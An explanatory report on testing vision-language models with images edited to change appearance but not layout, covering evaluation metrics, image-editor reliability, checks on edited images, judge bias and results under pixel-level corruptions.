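# Testing Vision-Language Models with Images Whose Appearance Changes but Whose Layout Does Not

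## What the tests change and what they hold fixed

A vision-language model (VLM) is a machine-learning model that takes an image and text and either answers in text or scores how well the two match. People use VLMs to describe photographs, answer questions about documents and guide robots. One way to test a VLM is to show it an image with a question, alter the image, and ask the same question again. Testers have long altered images with pixel-level corruptions such as noise, blur or compression, which work the same way whatever the image shows. Generative image editors, models that rewrite an image according to an instruction, a mask or a reference picture, let a tester change a ceramic mug to wood, or day to night, while leaving every object in place.

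The meaning of a score from such a test depends on whether the edit changed only what it was meant to change, and whether the correct answer to the question stayed the same.

### From pixels to an answer

Most current VLMs join a visual encoder to a language model, a design that Vo's *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) explains for newcomers. The encoder cuts the image into small square patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers, and combines information across patches through several layers of computation. The language model receives the resulting visual tokens along with the question's text tokens, each of which is a word or part of one. It then computes a probability for every possible next token and builds its answer one token at a time. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), Google's open model Gemma 3 divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels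 into a grid of 64 by 64 patches, or 4,096 in all, then averages over neighbouring patches to shrink the grid to 16 by 16, or 256 visual tokens. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL instead uses a small network to compress each two-by-two block of features into one token (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025).

The grid divides the picture into squares regardless of where the objects are. Each Gemma 3 token stands for a square 56 pixels wide, so where a mug touches a kettle, one square can contain parts of both. *A More Word-like Image Tokenization for MLLMs* (2026) says that, as a result, patch features often mix several meanings, and that this mixture carries over into the tokens that reach the language model.

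### Layout and appearance

An image's spatial layout is which entities are in the scene and the position, outline and size of each one in the image. Its appearance is how the scene looks with that layout, including colour, texture, material, lighting, weather and rendering style. A layout-preserving edit changes the appearance but not the layout.

Computer graphics offers a more formal version. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RoboStressBench*, a test of VLMs for robots, write an image as

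I = F(M, V, L, G)

where M is material, V viewpoint, L lighting and G geometry. A layout-preserving edit changes M or L and holds V and G constant. Viewpoint has to stay constant too, because moving the camera shifts every outline in the image even if nothing in the room has moved. Rendering style has no letter of its own, since the formula describes how light reaches a camera and a watercolour does not come about that way. Yin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing*, do include it. They test models that assign a category to every pixel, and they group style with colour, material and weather under appearance, and size and position under geometry.

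In practice, the division saves labelling. If no outline moves, a mask drawn around the mug in the original photograph still fits the edited one, which is why Yin and colleagues reuse their labels. Wu and colleagues, whose edits also include occlusions and new viewpoints, reuse location labels only when the two images still line up pixel for pixel, and draw new ones otherwise. The division also matches the strengths and weaknesses of editing models in 2025. *Image Editing As Programs with Diffusion Models*, a paper from that year on instruction-driven editing, reports good results for changes to attributes or overall style and poor results for edits that required rearranging the scene.

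Appearance and layout can't be separated perfectly. A believable wooden mug may need a thicker rim than a ceramic one, and snow or darkness can hide an edge. How much change in layout is acceptable depends on the test. A slightly thicker rim doesn't matter when the question is which object is to the left of the kettle, but it makes a test that scores outlines somewhat less reliable.

### One scene, three edits

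A tester might start with a daylight photograph of a kitchen counter, with a red ceramic mug to the left of a steel kettle. The tester then makes three versions, each from the original: one at night, one as a watercolour, and one with a wooden mug.

| Question | Original | Night | Watercolour | Wooden mug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is left of the kettle? | the mug | the mug | the mug | the mug |
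| How many objects are on the counter? | two | two | two | two |
| What colour is the mug? | red | red, or nearly black | red, if the palette stays | brown |
| What is the mug made of? | ceramic | ceramic, but harder to see | ceramic, but barely visible | wood |
| Is it day or night? | day | night | day | day |
| Is this a photograph? | yes | yes | no | yes |
| What is right of the red mug? | the kettle | the kettle | the kettle | there is no red mug |

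The answers in the first two rows never change, because those questions are about layout. The answers in the colour and material rows do change, because colour and material are part of appearance, which the edit is free to alter. This is easy to overlook because it is natural to think of "red" as part of the scene's content. So no edit preserves the answer to every question. Turning the mug to wood is an answer-preserving edit for "what is left of the kettle?" but an answer-changing edit for "what colour is the mug?". The question in the last row is about position, but it identifies the mug by colour, so it no longer refers to anything in the wooden version.

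Changing a scene to night can make questions about colour ambiguous. *Probing Perceptual Constancy in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) explains colour constancy with a white wall, which people still see as white when the light changes its shade. Similarly, a red mug shown at night is still red if the question asks for the mug's own colour, but if it asks how the mug looks in the picture, the answer may be dark brown or close to black. A tester who accepts only "red" has chosen the first reading without telling the model.

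The same problem arises with material. *AppCon-Bench* (Jimenez-Navarro, Serrano and Masia, 2026) showed people and 12 VLMs computer-rendered objects and asked which of two candidates had the same material as a reference object. When only the lighting differed, people chose correctly 77% of the time and the best model, Qwen3.8-27B, 80% (guessing would give 50%). The team selected trials by difficulty and avoided uninformative pairings, so these figures do not show how often people misjudge materials in everyday life. But some wrong answers about material after a change of light are errors that a careful person would make too.

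Test designers choose the question to suit the edit. *ColorBench* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) recolours each of 493 images in nine ways, by rotating the hues of the whole picture, of the part that matters to the question, or of the largest part that does not. Its questions about these images all have answers that do not depend on colour. *VisualFLIP* (2026) instead uses pairs of images in which a small change to a colour, a printed value or a count changes the correct answer.

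The distinction between edits that preserve the correct answer and edits that change it goes back at least to *Towards Causal VQA*, a 2019 paper on visual question answering by Agarwal, Shetty and Fritz, which called them invariant and covariant edits. Its edits erased objects. Erasing a person doesn't change the colour of a surfboard, but erasing one of the objects that a question asks the model to count lowers the correct answer by one. Both edits alter the layout, so whether an edit keeps the layout doesn't determine whether it keeps the answer.

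### Recognising a thing and placing its attribute

Entity recognition is correctly identifying the things in an image. Attribute grounding is assigning an attribute, such as a colour or a state, to the entity at the right location. If a model shown the watercolour answers that a vase stands left of the kettle, it has made a recognition error. If it names the mug and the kettle correctly but says the kettle is red, when the red in the picture belongs to a different object, it has made a grounding error. Questions about which objects are present would not expose this second error.

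A model can get a colour wrong without making a grounding error. If it calls the red mug orange, it has found the right object but misjudged the shade. A grounding error is more likely when the wrong answer correctly describes a neighbouring object.

Some colour questions also need no grounding. The colour recognition task in *ColorBench* includes questions about the colour of a given object and questions about whether a colour is present anywhere in the image. A model that listed the objects and colours in an image without linking them could answer every question about a colour's presence correctly. It might even score well on questions about an object's colour by guessing a typical one, such as silver for a kettle.

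The way VLMs process images gives some reason to expect a model to be better at one of the two abilities than the other. To recognise the mug, a model can use evidence from almost any part of it. To attach "red" to the mug and "silver" to the kettle, it has to keep track of which tokens belong to which object, and some tokens contain parts of both. This mechanism is plausible rather than demonstrated. The encoder passes information between patches, so a token can also carry information from outside its own patch, which could help grounding as easily as hurt it.

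### Accuracy drop and flip rate

The accuracy drop is accuracy on the original images minus accuracy on the altered ones, in percentage points. Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 items correctly on the originals. After the edit, 60 items go from right to wrong and 40 go from wrong to right, which leaves 680 correct. Accuracy has fallen from 70% to 68%, a drop of 2 points, although correctness has changed on 100 items, or 10%. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, a large suite of pixel-level corruptions, write the relation as a subtraction:

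accuracy drop = share right-to-wrong − share wrong-to-right = 6% − 4% = 2 points

The flip rate is the share of items on which the model's answer changes at all. In the example it is at least 10%, but it may be higher because the model may have swapped one wrong answer for another on some of the 260 items it got wrong both times. If it did so on 30 of them, the flip rate is 13%. Yes/no questions have only one wrong answer, so with them the flip rate would be exactly 10%.

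Papers define "flip rate" differently. Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, count any changed answer, as this report does. Saxena and colleagues count only answers that change from right to wrong, which would give a flip rate of 6% in the example.

In practice, gains and losses in correct answers can almost cancel out. One alteration in *VLM-RobustBench*, equalisation, spreads out an image's brightness values. On MMMU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions, it turned 2.7% of answers from right to wrong and 2.6% from wrong to right, averaged over nine models, for a net drop of 0.1 points. When Wani and colleagues shifted images within their frames, a small Qwen model lost 694 correct answers and gained 618.

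The simplest of the three models that Agarwal and colleagues tested, a network without attention layers, changed 17.9% of its answers after irrelevant objects were removed from the images, with 7.44% going from right to wrong and 6.93% from wrong to right. They note that a model choosing at random among its 3,000 possible answers would switch from a wrong answer to the right one on only about 0.013% of items, and infer that the erased objects had been influencing the answers. This comparison overstates their case, because a model's second choice is far more likely to be right than a random pick. The model still should not have changed its answers, since nothing relevant to the question had changed.

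Several things complicate the reading of these numbers:

- A flip is a fault only after an answer-preserving edit. After an answer-changing edit, a model that was right before has to flip to stay right.
- Models that sample their words at random change some answers between two runs on the same image, so a flip rate needs a repeat run on the originals beside it.
- Per-image scores get harsher as the number of versions grows. Wani and colleagues found that a single alteration flipped the answer 7.9% of the time, but 37.6% of images had at least one alteration that did so.
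- A weak model has little to lose. In *RoboStressBench* the InternVL3.5 models went from 10.0% to 9.9% after editing, which is no sign of robustness.

A model can also give the same answer to both images while processing them differently. Wani and colleagues compared internal representations as well as answers and found that some answers stayed the same even though the representations shifted greatly.

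### Why "out-of-distribution" is hard to define

An out-of-distribution (OOD) test uses inputs that differ systematically from those the model was trained or normally tested on. It was fairly easy to tell whether a test was OOD for older image classifiers, because they had a fixed list of categories and often a public training set. *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reviews the two standard forms of shift. In a semantic shift, the test contains categories that are absent from training. In a covariate shift, the categories are familiar but the images look different. Formally, P(x) changes between training and test while P(y|x) stays the same, where x is the image and y is the label. Editing an image without changing its layout, then asking a question whose answer should stay the same, is an attempt at a covariate shift.

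Both definitions require knowledge of the training distribution, which is mostly unavailable for VLMs. Lin and colleagues give two reasons. VLMs work with an open vocabulary, so there is no finite list of categories that a new category could fall outside. Most developers also publish at most the model's parameters, not its training data.

In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) sorted about 200 million web images into natural pictures and renditions such as paintings and sketches. At least 7.9%, or some 16 million, were renditions, compared with at least 0.4% in ImageNet, the standard training set for older classifiers. When they trained CLIP, a model that scores how well images and captions match, on natural images only, its performance on renditions dropped noticeably. The watercolour of the mug and kettle would therefore have been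 a strange input for an ImageNet classifier, but is probably familiar to a VLM trained on web images.

Lin and colleagues respond by redefining an OOD object as one that is marginal to the scene or appears in an unusual form. To find such objects, they take ordinary photographs and street scenes from existing datasets and use two models, CLIP and BLIP-2, to score how well each object's name fits the image. Objects that score poorly with both models go into the hard set. When asked whether an image contained a given object, GPT-4o was right 92% of the time for ordinary objects and 65% for hard ones. By this definition, a mug half hidden behind the kettle in a daylight photograph could be OOD, while the watercolour might not be, because both objects are in plain view.

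The definition is workable, but it comes close to selecting images for their difficulty. For open models, Lin and colleagues compare their items with training data and report negligible overlap for 49 of 50 models. For closed models, their evidence that the images are out of distribution is the fall in accuracy. It would be circular to then explain the fall by saying the images are out of distribution, and images can be hard for many other reasons, such as small or hidden objects.

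Comparing each edited image with its own original can avoid most of this, because measuring a change in the answers requires no claim about training data. But the problem remains when the answers do not change. A model that still finds the mug in the watercolour may be able to recognise objects in an unfamiliar style, or it may have trained on thousands of painted mugs, and the score is the same in both cases.

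## Making and checking the edited images

Most current image editors can turn a ceramic mug into a wooden one in under a minute. Checking that the result is a fair test item takes longer, because the editor may also have altered another object, such as a kettle, or changed nothing.

### From a labelled photograph to a test item

Pipelines differ in detail, but most follow these steps:

1. The tester chooses images with known labels, such as object outlines or questions with answers.
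2. The tester writes an instruction that names the change and lists what must stay, as *CompoSET* (2026) and *SABRE* (2026) also do. For the mug it might read: "Make the red mug out of plain wood. Keep its position, outline and size. Leave the kettle, counter, lighting and camera angle as they are."
3. The editor produces one or more candidates.
4. A program, a VLM or a person compares each candidate with the original, and the tester discards the failures or tries again.
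5. The tester carries the old labels over to the accepted image and corrects any that the edit has made false.

The fourth step can feed back into the second. For *Would you still call this Dax?*, Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026) built a set of 19,176 images of familiar and invented objects, many of them edited, and used Google's Gemini-2.5 Flash as the judge. When the judge rejected an edit, it also wrote a new instruction describing that object's parts, colours and textures. The editor then tried again, up to ten times.

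The last step depends on the question, because the wooden mug needs a new colour label but keeps its old position label. *VICO* (2026) avoids relabelling photographs by protecting the region the question asks about and discarding any edit that changes it. For computer-generated scenes, the same pipeline edits a written description of the scene, renders the scene again and recomputes the answer from the description. *Beyond Plausibility* (2026) also uses rendering to show exactly what a correct edit should look like. A photograph has no source file to render again, so the tester has to judge the edit from the pixels.

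### Why editors change more than the instruction asks

Many instruction-following editors contain a VLM. *DiE-VL* (2026) describes a design in which the VLM encodes the original image and the instruction as numbers. These numbers guide a diffusion model, which builds an image by removing noise in many small steps, and a decoder turns the result into pixels. Step1X-Edit and Alibaba's Qwen-Image-Edit, both open editors, work this way.

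An editor of this kind generates a whole new picture, which should match the old one everywhere except at the mug. In *Agent Banana* (2026), a study of repeated editing, regions that no instruction mentioned gradually drifted toward the textures and style that the generator tends to produce. Training does not always penalise such drift. *Learning an Image Editing Model without Image Editing Pairs* (2025) describes an editor trained on a VLM's feedback. Details and positions in its output could shift because nothing in its training compared the unedited regions pixel by pixel.

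Editing can also move the whole frame. Lyu and Lei (2026) report in *SeamEdit* that closed editors return image tiles slightly shifted, rotated or rescaled, often with altered colours. *Mitigating Content Shift and Hallucination in GenAI Image Editing via Structural Refinement* (2026) reports that some editors also change the field of view, which cuts off part of the scene at the border or adds invented content there.

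Other failures are easier to see. *From Masks to Pixels and Meaning* (2026) lists images left almost unchanged, edits that repaint large areas outside the target, and changes that do not match the instruction. In one satellite image from *SatEdit* (2026), OpenAI's GPT Image 2 was asked to add housing in a marked area and also added houses to the unmarked upper half.

For a local edit, the tester can avoid some of this by keeping only the part of the output that was supposed to change. *HorizonWeaver* (Soroco, Pittaluga and colleagues, 2026) cuts individual vehicles, pedestrians and traffic lights out of driving scenes, edits each crop, and blends it back into the original photograph. This protects the rest of the image, but it can also preserve details that should have changed. For example, a polished steel kettle would still reflect a red mug after the mug had been changed to wood. The method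 also can't help with night or watercolour versions, where every pixel is supposed to change.

### How reliable the editors are

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *EdiVal-Agent*, tested 16 editors on 572 real images with nine kinds of instruction, from recolouring an object to changing how many there are. Each image went through three edits in a row. An automatic system checked whether the editor had followed each instruction and scored how similar the unedited content remained, on a scale up to 100. These are the results for some of the editors:

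| Editor | First edit correct | Similarity of unedited content after first edit | All three edits correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seedream 4.0 | 75.9% | 92.5 | 41.6% |
| FLUX.2-max | 75.6% | 92.9 | 39.4% |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 75.2% | 94.5 | 40.1% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 73.9% | 93.5 | 38.6% |
| GPT-Image-1 | 73.1% | 81.0 | 38.4% |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 72.9% | 84.2 | 22.6% |
| FLUX.1-Kontext-dev | 60.0% | 95.3 | 16.6% |

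If each edit succeeded independently at the first-edit rate, Seedream would complete all three edits 43.8% of the time, which is close to its actual rate. Qwen-Image-Edit would complete all three 38.7% of the time, but its actual rate was only 22.6%, so it became less reliable when editing its own output. Making the night, watercolour and wooden versions each from the original photograph is therefore safer than making one from another.

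The first-edit figures probably understate how well these editors handle layout-preserving edits, because the edits tested also included instructions to move objects and change their number. Nano Banana did better on colour and material than on position and count, and Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in other editors. In *GIE-Bench*, Qian, Lu and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-Image-1 carried out 95.6% of colour changes, but only 63.1% of layout changes and 45.1% of size changes. Its figure across all nine types of edit was 85.0%.

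GPT-Image-1 was much worse at leaving the rest of the picture unchanged. Qian and colleagues masked out the target object and compared what remained using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images. GPT-Image-1 scored 0.57. The best editor on this measure, OneDiffusion, scored 0.96 but followed only 29.8% of the instructions. GPT-Image-1 scored 0.95 on another measure, which compares what the unmasked regions depict. This suggests that it kept most of the content but redrew it.

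The similarity scores in the table also measure content more than position. Chen and colleagues compared image features because a small shift of a well-preserved object would have sharply lowered a pixel-by-pixel score. This makes sense for rating editors, but a similarity of 94 does not show that every outline stayed in place. Chen and colleagues also left out style changes, which they considered too loosely defined to score, so the table does not show how often a watercolour version would succeed.

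Newer editors still sometimes fail to make the requested change or alter parts of the image that should stay the same. *Localize, Don't Beautify* (2026) tested several, including GPT Image 2.6, Nano Banana 2.1 and FLUX 3, on previews of cosmetic surgery. FLUX 3 preserved the person's identity best, but for facelift-like requests it mostly returned the photograph unchanged. Across all the tasks in *Image-Space Rule Discovery* (2026), Nano Banana Pro produced the target result 53.0% of the time, and 48.7% when preserving the rest of the image was also required. Its strict success rate was 88.4% on five marking and filling tasks but only 4.5% on copying. Another benchmark, *Can You Find the Edit When Nothing Looks Wrong?* (2026), used four editors to replace things in photographs with implausible alternatives, and the intended implausibility appeared in 74.4% of cases.

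### Checking outlines and positions

Before comparing two images, the tester has to line them up. Qian and colleagues find distinctive points that appear in both, then calculate the shift, rotation, scaling and shear that best map one set onto the other. Lyu and Lei apply such a correction only if the matched points are numerous, well spread and consistent with a small movement, because a few bad matches could distort an image that was fine. If the tester aligns an image for the check, the tester should also give the VLM the aligned version, because that is the version that was checked.

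The choice of alignment method can change which part of an edited image is marked as altered. *Seeing the Edit* (2026) used a program to mark the altered region of each edited image by comparing it with the original. When the researchers aligned the image pairs differently, the new regions overlapped the old ones by a median of only 0.42, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

One way to check the layout is to compare edge maps. An edge detector marks the pixels where brightness changes sharply, which produces something like a line drawing, and SSIM measures how similar two of these drawings are. For a pair of matching windows x and y,

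SSIM = (2μₓμᵧ + c₁)(2σₓᵧ + c₂) / ((μₓ² + μᵧ² + c₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + c₂))

where μ is the mean pixel value, σ² the variance, σₓᵧ the covariance, and c₁ and c₂ small constants that prevent division by zero. The score is usually an average over many windows. Soroco and colleagues use this check when they change the colour of a traffic light. A VLM has to confirm that the crop shows a plausible traffic light of the requested colour, and the edge maps have to score above a fixed threshold.

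Edge maps work well for recolouring, because a red light and a green light have nearly the same outline, but less well for changes of material or lighting. Wood grain adds lines inside a mug, and darkness removes lines around it, so a good edit can score poorly. A strict threshold would then keep the wooden mugs with the least visible grain. For global changes such as weather and season, Soroco and colleagues instead ask a VLM whether both images show the same scene. For colour edits, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *GEditBench v2*, compute SSIM on lightness alone, which allows a change of hue but still penalises a change of shape.

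Another option is to run an object detector on both images and compare the boxes or masks it finds. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two regions share divided by the area they cover together. Suppose the mug's box is 100 pixels square and the editor moves the mug 10 pixels to the right. The boxes share 9,000 pixels and together cover 11,000, for an IoU of 0.82. If a spoon's box is 20 pixels square, the same movement gives 200 shared pixels out of 600, for an IoU of 0.33. A single threshold for all objects would therefore be too strict for small ones or too lenient for large ones.

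Box overlap doesn't detect changes inside the box, such as a lost handle or a kettle that has turned from steel to brass. It also depends on a detector that can fail on unusual images. If the detector can't find a mug in a watercolour, the pipeline rejects the image even though the mug is there. The remaining images are the ones that were easy for a vision model, so a VLM may look more robust than it is.

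Combining checks helps because they fail on different images. In *EditInspector* (2025), a check based on an object detector had 64% balanced accuracy at finding significant visual flaws (guessing gives 50%), and OpenAI's GPT-4o had 65.7%. Always choosing the correct answer when the two disagreed would have raised this to 86.8%. That figure is an upper limit, because a real system has no way to tell in advance which check is right.

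### VLM judges and human reviewers

A VLM can check things that outlines don't show, such as whether the mug now looks wooden. *SafetyPairs* (2025) turns each edit into about five yes/no questions, some about facts that should stay the same and some about facts that should change, and accepts the image only if every answer is as expected. For the wooden mug, the questions might include "Is the mug left of the kettle?" and "Is the mug made of wood?" Using specific questions makes the VLM's task easier, but it can only catch changes that the questions cover, so an extra spoon would be missed if no question asked about the number of objects.

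Other pipelines show the judge both images and ask it to report any unwanted change. The instructions often tell it to be lenient. The prompt in *ViPER* (2025) allows small overall shifts in brightness, contrast or colour, and one in *Why Do DiT Editors Drift?* (2026) tells the judge to be forgiving about minor side effects. This is reasonable when the aim is a good picture, but a small colour shift can change the answer in a test that asks whether the mug is red or orange.

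VLM judges also miss clear errors. Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, added errors to good images and text answers, then checked whether four VLMs, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, rated the damaged versions lower. In some settings the VLMs missed more than half of the errors, and they had particular trouble with spatial relations and fine details. *V-CAPE* (2026) compared VLMs' judgments with human accept/reject decisions on 40,000 pairs of product images. Better prompts helped the VLMs only a little, and the paper concluded that they cannot yet reliably verify that a specific object has stayed the same.

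Judges do better when they choose between two candidates than when they score one. Jiang and colleagues trained a small judge for such comparisons, and it agreed with experts on 81.8% of pairs, compared with 76.9% for GPT-5.1. But the better of two images of a wooden mug may still show the mug in the wrong place, so a tester who picks candidates this way also needs to check separately that the winner is good enough.

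Retrying until a judge accepts the edit doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose a judge accepts every good edit and half of the bad ones, and each attempt is independent. If the editor succeeds 75% of the time, bad edits make up 0.125 / 0.875, or 14%, of the accepted images. If it succeeds only 30% of the time on a hard edit, they make up 0.35 / 0.65, or 54%. More attempts produce more accepted images but don't change these percentages. Bad images are therefore most common in the categories that are hardest to edit, where a tester would expect the VLM's accuracy to fall anyway.

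Human review is the most trusted check, though reviewers sometimes disagree. When Chen and colleagues asked whether edits had followed their instructions, raters agreed with one another 85.5% of the time. The system that combined a detector with a VLM matched the raters' judgments 81.3% of the time, and the same VLM alone matched them 75.2% of the time. Review also takes a lot of work. Qian and colleagues went through 6,000 pairs of images and instructions by hand to produce a benchmark of 1,080. This review removed poor masks and instructions and balanced the categories before any editing took place, so the reduction doesn't measure how often the editors failed.

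*MissingBench-Verified* (2026), a test in which the edits remove an essential part of an object, has an unusually explicit review procedure. Three people saw all 452 edited images and all 452 originals in mixed order, without knowing which were which. They answered the same question as the models and rated visible editing flaws from 1 to 5. An item went back for re-editing if at least two people answered wrongly on either image, or if at least two rated the edited image's flaws 4 or higher. This happened to 21 items.

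Such a review confirms that a person can still find the right answer, but it isn't designed to check that the layout stayed the same, because the reviewers don't compare the two versions side by side. They would have no reason to notice if the kettle had moved slightly. *DreamRealm* (2026) adds a second round in which reviewers look at all versions of an image together. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026) measures how often reviewers report changes that aren't there by hiding placebos among the items, which are files saved again with no visible difference.

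### When one model family edits, judges and takes the test

In the study by Tür and colleagues, two Gemini image models made the generative edits. Gemini-2.5 Flash judged the edits and was also one of the five models tested. This overlap can favour Gemini-2.5 Flash even if it judges edits by other Gemini models without bias.

Suppose the editor adds a spoon to the kitchen counter and the judge misses it. The image enters the test with the old label, "two objects", so a model that also misses the spoon gets credit for answering "two", and the correct answer, "three", is marked wrong. The filter can also remove images that are hard for the judge but not for other models, which makes the set easier for models related to the judge in particular.

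There is little direct evidence of how large these effects are for edited images. Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, used 1.29 million scored captions from 12 models and found that judges tended to favour their own captions, and sometimes those of related models. Research on text judges is less consistent. One study cited in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) compared 20 judges on pairs of equal quality and found that eight favoured their own output and nine disfavoured it. These studies all measure preferences between texts, but models could share a failure to see the spoon without having any such preference.

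*GIE-Bench* offers a closer comparison, with two models judging the editor GPT-Image-1. GPT-4o, which comes from the same company as the editor, gave it a success rate of 85.0%, while Google's Gemini-2-Flash gave it 82.4%. The gap was wider on object removal, at 83.2% against 73.5%. GPT-4o could be biased towards its own company's editor, or the two judges could differ in how accurately they read images. A tester who relied on one judge would have missed the gap.

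Koyama and colleagues reduced the bias in their setting by combining several models' judgements. For an edited test set, the simplest precaution is to use a judge from a model family that is not being tested and have people check a random sample of the images it accepts.

### What invalid edits do to a score

An edit is valid if the edited image shows the intended change, preserves what should stay the same, and still fits the reference answer. Tür and colleagues checked edit validity by hand on 100 random image pairs. Each pair showed an object before and after one further step of a high-level edit, such as a change of texture, style or shape. They judged 18 pairs noisy or undesirable because the edit had not worked or something else had changed too, as when the editor removed one part of an object and added another elsewhere.

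The sample included edits that add parts, remove parts or deform the shape, so 18% is not the error rate for layout-preserving edits alone. With a sample of 100, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 27%. But the images had already been through an automatic judge with retries, so a substantial share of errors can remain after this kind of filtering.

To see what this could do to a result, suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly on the original images and would also answer 90% correctly on properly edited ones. Its true accuracy drop is zero. Now suppose 18% of the edited items are invalid and the model scores 30% on them, because the reference answer no longer matches most of the pictures. Its measured accuracy is

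0.82 × 90% + 0.18 × 30% = 73.8% + 5.4% = 79.2%

Invalid images can cause a drop in measured accuracy that has nothing to do with the model. The size of this false drop is the share of invalid items multiplied by the difference between accuracy on valid and invalid items. If that difference is 60 points, and 5% of the night images and 18% of the wooden ones are invalid, the same model would seem to lose 3 points at night and 10.8 on wood. A reader might then conclude that the model has trouble with materials.

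Invalid edits can also make a real weakness look smaller. If the editor returns some photographs unchanged, the tested model does as well on them as on the originals. Suppose a model scores 90% on the original photographs and 70% on properly edited ones. If 18% of the items in the edited set are unchanged and the model still scores 90% on those, its measured accuracy is 73.6%, and the drop appears to be 16.4 points instead of 20.

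The errors can change the ranking of models as well as their scores, because they don't affect all models equally. If the editor has accidentally turned the red mug orange, a model that bases its answer on the image will answer "orange" and be marked wrong, while a model that answers "red" because mugs are often red will be marked right.

### Controls

The most direct control is a no-change edit. The tester tells the editor to reproduce the original photograph exactly, then asks the model the same questions about the result. If a model scores 90% on the originals, 87% on the reproductions and 80% on the wooden versions, about 3 of the 10 lost points come from passing the image through the editor, and about 7 from the change of material and any errors in that edit. The control also covers side effects such as a change of resolution. In *MissingBench-Verified*, for example, the editor could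 return a 450-pixel-square photograph at 1,024 pixels square.

A no-change edit works as a control only if the editor regenerates the image. If the editor returns the original file, the control will show no loss, even though the same editor may damage the image when changing its appearance to wood. It therefore helps to measure how much the pixels changed in both conditions.

*What Generation Knows* (2026) uses a stricter control that matches the amount of change. The method finds the region that an edit altered most, then makes another version of the original with the same average pixel change in that region but keeps the subject's shape and meaning. Applied to the mug, this control would show whether a model reacts to wood or to any visible change of that size in that place.

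Human accuracy on the edited set gives a second reference point. If people also do worse on the night images, some of the model's errors come from answers that are hard to see. In *MissingBench-Verified*, people answered correctly on 97.6% of the edited images and 100% of the originals. But the same people had decided which items needed re-editing, which partly ensured high scores. A new group of reviewers would give a fairer figure. The original reviewers also gave the edited images an average flaw rating of 2.8, compared with 1.4 for the originals, so even images that keep the right answer can look edited.

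Repeating the test with a second editor helps to separate the effect of the material from the effects of a particular editor. *Seeing the Edit* gave the same instructions to Nano Banana and Qwen-Image-Edit, then resized and processed the resulting files identically. Qwen usually followed the instructions about as closely as Nano Banana, but it regenerated the whole scene for a few prompts. If a VLM loses 8 points on one editor's wooden mugs and 1 point on the other's, the material alone can't explain the loss. The first editor may have damaged the images, or the second may have barely changed the mugs, and the tester has to look at the images to find out which.

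## Results with noise, blur and other pixel-level corruptions

A short program can apply a pixel-level corruption without an editor or a judge, and anyone with the program and its settings can repeat the test exactly. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, whose design most later suites follow. It applies 15 corruptions to ImageNet photographs, each at five levels of severity. The corruptions fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather, and digital effects such as compression.

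### How VLM-RobustBench measures the damage

Saxena and colleagues extended the idea to VLMs with 49 kinds of alteration. Forty-two have low, middle and high severities, and the other seven, such as turning the picture upside down, are either on or off, giving 133 settings in total. They tested 11 open models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 30 billion parameters. The averages below exclude two Qwen models that write out their reasoning before answering and cover the other nine, which answer directly.

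The questions come from two existing sets: MMBench, which mostly requires looking at the picture, and the exam-style MMMU-Pro. The team used a fifth of each set (869 and 532 questions, respectively) to keep the number of runs manageable. A one-point difference for a single model on MMBench therefore equals about nine questions.

A model can answer some of these questions without seeing anything, so the team also ran every model with the image removed. This gives two measures:

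visual gain = accuracy on clean images − accuracy without the image

relative corruption error = (accuracy drop / visual gain) × 100%

Molmo2-8B answers 88.4% of the MMBench questions correctly with clean images and 40.0% from the text alone, a visual gain of 48.4 points. The most damaging corruption lowers its accuracy by 33.9 points, to 54.5%. The relative corruption error is the share of the visual gain that is lost, here 33.9 / 48.4, or about 70%.

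Relative error becomes unreliable when the visual gain is small. The average gain is 46.7 points on MMBench but only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro. Qwen3-VL-4B gains just 7.1 points from the MMMU-Pro images and loses 7.4 under the worst corruptions, for a relative error of 104%. Saxena and colleagues call settings above 100% truly adversarial, but the excess here comes from one or two questions. Averaged over all 133 settings, the same model has a relative error of −6.8%, which means that corrupting the images raised its accuracy by only about half a point.

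### "Semantically strong but spatially fragile"

The strongest darkening in the suite cuts brightness to a tenth and lowers MMBench accuracy by an average of 1.6 points. Glass blur, which imitates frosted glass by swapping pixels with their near neighbours, lowers it by 8.1 points at the mildest setting, although the darkened picture looks much worse to a person than the blurred one. Heavy JPEG compression lowers accuracy by 0.3 points for the Qwen models and 0.6 for the InternVL models. The elastic transform, which stretches and squeezes small regions of the picture, lowers accuracy by an average of 25.3 points at full strength.

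Saxena and colleagues conclude from results like these that current VLMs are "semantically strong but spatially fragile". They mean that the models still recognise an image's content when its colour and clarity are degraded, but fail when its pixels are moved.

Saxena and colleagues explain these results with a hypothesis that their experiments do not test directly. The visual encoder cuts an image into patches, and during training it has learned what patches of ordinary photographs look like. If the rim of a mug crosses a patch, darkening makes the rim fainter but does not change its shape. Glass blur breaks the rim into scattered specks, and the patch may no longer resemble anything the encoder has learned.

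The figures for darkening are slightly inconsistent. A breakdown by family shows an average accuracy drop of 4.0 points for the three Qwen models that answer directly, but only 3.1% of their answers went from right to wrong, and the drop cannot be larger than that share. Even a drop of 4.0 points under strong darkening is smaller than the 7.0 points these models lose under mild glass blur.

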